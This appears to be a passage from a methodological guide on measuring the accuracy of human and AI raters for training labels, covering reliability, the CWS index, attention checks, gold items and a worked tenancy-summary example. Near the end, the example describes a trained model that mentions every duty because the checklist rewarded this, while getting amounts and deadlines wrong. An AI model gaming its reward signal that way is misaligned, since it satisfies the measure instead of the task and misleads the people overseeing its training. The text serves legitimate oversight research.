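Partial answers from experts can measure a rater's accuracy on questions too broad for any one expert, even when nobody has established the right answers. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) covers multiple-choice questions where each option belongs to a different field. An expert picked at random checks only the option from their own field and can often rule it out. Suppose each question has four options and a rater's choice matches the ruled-out option 10% of the time. If each of the three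 wrong options is equally likely to be ruled out, the rater must be wrong about 30% of the time.

Repeating an identical item tests whether a rater is steady over time, rewording it tests sensitivity to wording, and reversing the order of a pair tests whether position matters. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend all three and suggest that repeating even a small subset of items would help, though they don't say how small. Identical repeats alone can overstate reliability. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), AI models rated how appropriate language learners' messages were. Repeated runs of the same setup agreed at 0.91 to 0.94, but the reliability of a single setup was only 0.74 once the analysis counted differences between prompts and models as error. Human raters may be less sensitive to wording, but a developer has to vary the wording to find out.

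Steps 4 and 5 are most useful together. If two raters each have a retest reliability of 0.70 and their ratings correlate at 0.35, their stable judgments correlate at 0.35/0.70 = 0.50. The raters' inconsistency explains some of the disagreement, but half the variance in one rater's stable judgments is not shared with the other's.

Qiu and colleagues built their similarity study this way, with overlapping raters, delayed repeats and "catch" items in which the two responses were identical. Raters repeated their own ratings of meaning about as reliably as their ratings of form, but they agreed with each other less on meaning (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.329) than on form (0.606). They therefore probably had different ideas of what counts as the same meaning. Alternatively, the pairs may have varied less in meaning than in form, which would also lower alpha.

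Step 6 uses the two regressions described earlier. Step 7 needs a fresh sample because the gold answers from the old model cover the old model's mistakes. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) sets two conditions for training on an easier stand-in for a task that people cannot judge well. Performance on the stand-in must reliably indicate performance on the real task, and that performance must carry over from training to deployment. A gold subset is such a stand-in, so both conditions apply to it.

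Mixing about 100 of the old items into the new batch helps show why accuracy has dropped. If it has dropped on the old items too, the raters have changed; if it has dropped only on the new outputs, the model has changed.

### An index that needs no gold answers

In 2003, the psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a way to assess experts in fields where nobody knows the right answers. They reasoned that a good judge gives different scores to different items and similar scores to the same item on different occasions. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) index divides the first quality, discrimination, by the lack of the second, inconsistency. For $n$ items rated $m$ times each, it is usually

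$$\mathrm{CWS}=\frac{m\sum_i(\bar x_i-\bar x)^2/(n-1)}{\sum_i\sum_j(x_{ij}-\bar x_i)^2/\big(n(m-1)\big)}$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the $j$th rating of item $i$, $\bar x_i$ is that item's average and $\bar x$ is the overall average.

In this made-up example, two raters score the accuracy of five answers from 1 to 10, on two occasions:

| Answer | Claims that are true | Words | Careful rater | Rater who goes by length |
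|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 120 | 9, 7 | 4, 4 |
| B | 85% | 300 | 6, 8 | 9, 10 |
| C | 75% | 60 | 7, 5 | 2, 2 |
| D | 60% | 240 | 3, 5 | 8, 8 |
| E | 50% | 180 | 4, 2 | 6, 5 |

The careful rater's averages are 8, 7, 6, 4 and 3, which gives a discrimination of 8.6. The two scores in each pair differ by 2 points, which gives an inconsistency of 2.0 and a CWS of 4.3. The other rater has a discrimination of 18.15 and an inconsistency of 0.2, for a CWS of about 91. Yet the careful rater's scores correlate at about 0.88 with the share of true claims on each occasion, while the other rater's correlate at about −0.1 on average. Length is easy to see and doesn't change between occasions, so a rater who relies on it will discriminate sharply and give nearly the same scores each time.

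Weiss and Shanteau recognised this weakness and treated a high score as necessary but not sufficient for expertise. The index has worked reasonably well when everyone is aiming at the same target. Among 12 experienced golfers, for example, rankings by CWS and by how close their putts landed correlated at 0.68. Raters of text have many more irrelevant features to follow than golfers do.

In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins had pilots, student pilots and geography students rate the risk in flying scenarios. The three groups' CWS scores, which divide discrimination by inconsistency, did not differ significantly, because qualified pilots discriminated most between scenarios but geography students were the most consistent. The researchers then added a task between the two rounds of rating so that participants would rely less on memory.

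With two ratings per item, the index also contains no more information than retest reliability. If $r$ is retest reliability in the form of an intraclass correlation,

$$\mathrm{CWS}=\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

The careful rater's CWS of 4.3 corresponds to a reliability of 0.62, and the other rater's CWS of 91 corresponds to 0.98. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), differences between questions accounted for 55.3% of the variance in AI judges' scores, and differences between repeated scores for the same question accounted for the other 44.7%. This gives a reliability of 0.553, or a CWS of about 3.5 with two ratings per question.

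A low CWS suggests that a rater is inconsistent or cannot tell the items apart, but it may also mean that the items are very similar, so developers should compare raters only on the same items. They should never use a high CWS to approve a task, because a consistent judge can still disagree with people. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) describes two small AI judges that gave exactly the same score three times in a row on 97.3% and 92.3% of responses. Their scores correlated at only 0.28 and 0.34 with the average of nine people's scores.

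### What the usual checks miss

An attention check tests whether a rater is reading. *Play Favorites* (2025) made check items by pairing answers with the wrong prompts, reversing the word order or deleting up to a third of the characters, and removed annotators who repeatedly failed. The rest passed more than 97% of the time. On the full dataset, however, alpha averaged 0.28, and the annotators' average ratings correlated at only 0.33 with experts' ratings. Both figures are low partly because most answers received similar scores. Still, spotting a scrambled sentence is much easier than judging whether an argument holds together.

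The same study shows how a lenient definition can make raters look accurate. The researchers counted a rating as accurate if it fell between the lowest and highest of three expert ratings. This range widens when the experts disagree more, which makes it easier for a rating to count as accurate. By this measure, annotators were 95% accurate on conciseness, although their average ratings correlated at just 0.12 with the experts'.

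A failed attention check is more informative than a passed one. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), only 24% of crowdworkers passed a check designed to be simple and visible, and the researchers concluded that long, subjective tasks do not suit crowdworkers. Two language models passed the same check, so a pass does not even show that a person read the text. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), the researchers excluded an annotator of German TikTok comments who passed the checks but had an average kappa of 0.13 with the others on one question. The exclusion was reasonable if the other annotators were right, but their agreement cannot establish that they were.

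The same problem affects the usual test of a reward model. Developers hold back some of the labels and measure how often the model predicts them. If every rater picks the longer answer, a model that has learned to do the same will score 100%, even if length has nothing to do with quality. Wu cites a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting the bug changed the preferred response in nearly half the examples. People found it only by inspecting the data by hand, months after release.

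Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe a subtler way for training and test labels to share an error. They suggest that long exposure to distressing material, under pressure and with little support, could change what raters reward. For example, strained raters might favour answers that offer immediate, unconditional validation. Suppose 20% of labels come from raters in this state, and the state makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer. The overall preference for that answer then rises by $0.20\times0.15$, or 3 percentage points, however many labels the developer collects. Held-out labels from the same raters contain the same shift, so the reward model's test accuracy doesn't reveal it.

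Shared working conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it seems. If raters work in groups of 200 and the judgments within a group correlate at 0.1, then 1,000 raters provide as much independent information as

$$\frac{1000}{1+(200-1)\times0.1}\approx48$$

This affects only the precision of the estimate. The 3-point shift would be there even if the raters were independent.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit plan, but they have no rater data and their percentages are only illustrations. A developer with timestamps and rater identities would look for preferences that drift during a session, change for many raters at once after a new policy, or shift only on distressing topics. The hypothesis loses support if no drift remains after controlling for topic, model version and changes to the rubric. An outsider would instead compare how models answer 200 prompts, half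 of them about trauma or loneliness, though any difference could have causes other than the raters' state. The developer's audit would be stronger if raters unknowingly judged the same items early and late in a shift, since only the rater's condition would differ.

Raters' confidence is easy to collect but is weak evidence of accuracy. Kaufman and Murali's programmers were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, AI suggestions made annotators more confident and moved their labels towards the AI's. AI raters' confidence may be no more informative. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), three models' stated confidence had almost no relationship to the size of their errors, and for two of them it was slightly higher when the error was larger. As the memory study suggested, a strong preference may still be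 a useful sign that a rater will repeat a choice, but the repeated choice can be wrong.

### Why gold items can be too easy

Gold items avoid many of these problems, but how developers choose them creates another. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) recommend items whose answers are certain and that look like the rest of the work. They select the pairs on which a reward model is most confident. On most of the six datasets they examined, the model's choice matched the human label for more than 90% of the pairs in the top tenth by confidence.

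An experiment with 90 annotators compared gold items, which are pairs with an obvious winner, with instructed items such as "Please select the first option". Annotators who got every gold item right were more accurate on the remaining questions than those who missed at least one, and this gap was larger than the one for instructed items. Gold items are therefore better at identifying careless raters, but they are poor at measuring accuracy on hard questions because their own answers are obvious.

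The items a reward model chooses may also hide its bias. If it learned from people who overrate length, it will be most certain about pairs in which the better answer is also longer, so a rater who looks only at length would pass. To prevent this, a developer can add pairs in which the more accurate answer is shorter. *Confirmation bias* (2025) similarly recommends that studies of AI oversight test cases in which the judge's initial belief is wrong.

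Consensus rules also tend to remove difficult items. *UrduMMLU* (2026), a benchmark of exam questions in Urdu, discarded 3,106 of 17,565 questions, and disagreement over the answer accounted for 51.9% of the exclusions. Discarding disputed questions makes sense for a benchmark that needs clear answers, but in a test of raters those questions may matter most, so it is worth paying someone to determine the correct answers to a sample of them.

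Raters who know that a bonus depends on gold items may also do just enough to pass. Liu and colleagues prove that this makes testing much less efficient. If effort is fixed, uncertainty about who passes falls exponentially as the number of items grows. If raters adjust their effort to the threshold, the variance of the result falls only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$, so going from 25 items to 100 reduces it by a factor of about 2.4. Liu and colleagues suggest a few tens to a hundred items.

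### How many items, and how many cues

A hundred items may be enough to catch a careless rater, but they give only a rough estimate of achievement. The usual 95% confidence interval for a correlation $r$ comes from converting it to $z=\operatorname{artanh}(r)$, adding and subtracting $1.96/\sqrt{n-3}$, and converting back. For an observed achievement of 0.30, this gives:

| Gold items | 95% interval for $r_a$ | Correct choices in random pairs |
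|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 to 0.53 | 51% to 68% |
| 100 | 0.11 to 0.47 | 54% to 66% |
| 200 | 0.17 to 0.42 | 55% to 64% |
| 400 | 0.21 to 0.39 | 57% to 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.24 to 0.36 | 58% to 62% |

With 100 items, a developer can't distinguish a nearly useless rater from a fairly good one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in achievement from 0.45 to 0.30 between two rounds of testing, a developer needs about 500 items in each round.

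Real intervals are often wider than the formula gives. For the better of Tiwari's two judges, with a correlation of 0.34 over 300 responses, the formula gives 0.24 to 0.44. Tiwari resampled the responses thousands of times and got 0.18 to 0.49. Even that may be too narrow, because the resampling treated each response as independent when the 300 responses came from only 100 prompts, so analysts should resample whole prompts.

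Rare labels are even harder. In one comparison in *Gold vs. Translation* (2026), three annotators all agreed on 84 of 100 items, but kappa was 0.25 and its confidence interval included zero. When nearly every item has the same label, agreement beyond chance depends on the few exceptions.

Using many cues can also make the estimate of $G$ too low, because the estimated weights are noisy. Held-out items expose the overfitting described earlier, but they do not correct this error. Suppose the true values are $R_e=0.5$, $R_s=0.8$ and $G=1$, with $C=0$. With 30 cues and 100 items, the two sets of predictions will correlate at only about 0.67, and an analyst would blame a rater who had weighted the cues correctly. The correlation rises to about 0.92 with 5 cues and 100 items, and to about 0.95 with 30 cues and 1,000 items. A short list of cues, chosen in advance, is therefore better than a long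 one unless the developer has thousands of gold answers.

### How accurate is accurate enough?

No single threshold suits every use of a label. Suppose a developer wants to know which of two models is better, and one of them truly gives the better answer on 55% of prompts. If raters choose correctly 60% of the time, that model will win only 51% of votes:

$$0.55\times0.60+0.45\times0.40=0.51$$

A 1-point lead over 50% equals two standard errors after about 10,000 votes. If raters are right 80% of the time, the model wins 53% of votes, and about 1,100 votes are enough. Weak raters can therefore still rank models, as long as their errors are independent and favour neither model.

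The same raters would be useless for deciding whether to block a single response. The threshold for blocking should depend on how bad each kind of error is. If missing a harmful response is 20 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, the developer should block whenever the chance of harm exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. The developer should set a maximum rate of misses and accept a fairly high rate of false alarms, and neither rate can be calculated from a correlation.

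When training a reward model, random error matters less than misweighting. A developer could therefore reasonably accept a retest reliability of 0.5 but insist on a high $G$, especially if the model can easily produce the cue that raters overweight.

### From weak term to action

| What the test finds | What to do | What will not help |
|---|---|---|
| Low $R_e$ | Give raters more evidence, or collect no label | More raters, more training |
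| Low retest reliability | Repeat the judgment and average | Selecting raters by confidence |
| Low $G$ | Tell raters how the cues relate to the criterion, or change the rubric | More ratings from the same people |
| Steady raters with differing policies | Choose a standard explicitly, or keep separate labels | Averaging without deciding |

The analyst should usually address low $R_e$ first, because it limits what the other remedies can achieve. Before giving up on a task, though, they should check whether $C$ is well above zero. If it is, the problem may be an incomplete cue list.

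This example and its figures are invented. A developer wants to train a model to summarise tenancy agreements. Raters score each summary from 1 to 10, and the criterion is the share of the tenant's duties that the summary states correctly. The developer draws 400 summaries at random. Two housing lawyers independently establish the gold answers, and a third settles disputes. Raters score 100 of the summaries again a week later. $C$ is close to zero throughout.

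| Round | $R_e$ | $G$ | $R_s$ | $r_a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters see only the summary | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| Raters also see the agreement | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.36 |
| Raters tick off each duty | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| Same form, newly trained model | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.42 |

In the first round, retest reliability is 0.70, so the developer considers averaging three judgments of each summary. That would triple the cost but raise achievement only from 0.14 to 0.16. The lowest term is $R_e$, because a summary contains few signs of what it has left out. The developer puts the agreement next to the summary, and achievement more than doubles.

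$G$ is now the weakest term. The fitted weights show that raters give high scores to summaries in plain, friendly language, even though these omit duties about as often as other summaries do. The developer tells the raters this and replaces the general score with a checklist of duties.

Raters disagree in a trial of the list. Retest reliability is 0.80, but different raters' scores correlate at 0.56, so their stable judgments correlate at only 0.70. Some raters skip duties that the law would impose anyway, such as paying rent on time, because they think tenants already know about them. Whether to count these duties depends on what the summary is for, so the developer decides that every duty counts and adds that to the instructions. The third round then goes ahead. Averaging is worthwhile at this point because three judgments per summary would raise achievement from 0.61 to about 0.66.

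After training, the developer tests 400 new summaries. The model now mentions nearly every duty, because the list rewarded this, but it often gets the amounts and deadlines wrong. A tick is now a weaker predictor of a correct statement, and $R_e$ has dropped to 0.55. The raters are as accurate as before on the old summaries mixed into the batch, so retraining them would waste money. The developer stops using the labels for training and changes the form to show each amount and deadline beside the matching clause of the agreement. The developer then has to test the new form in the same way.
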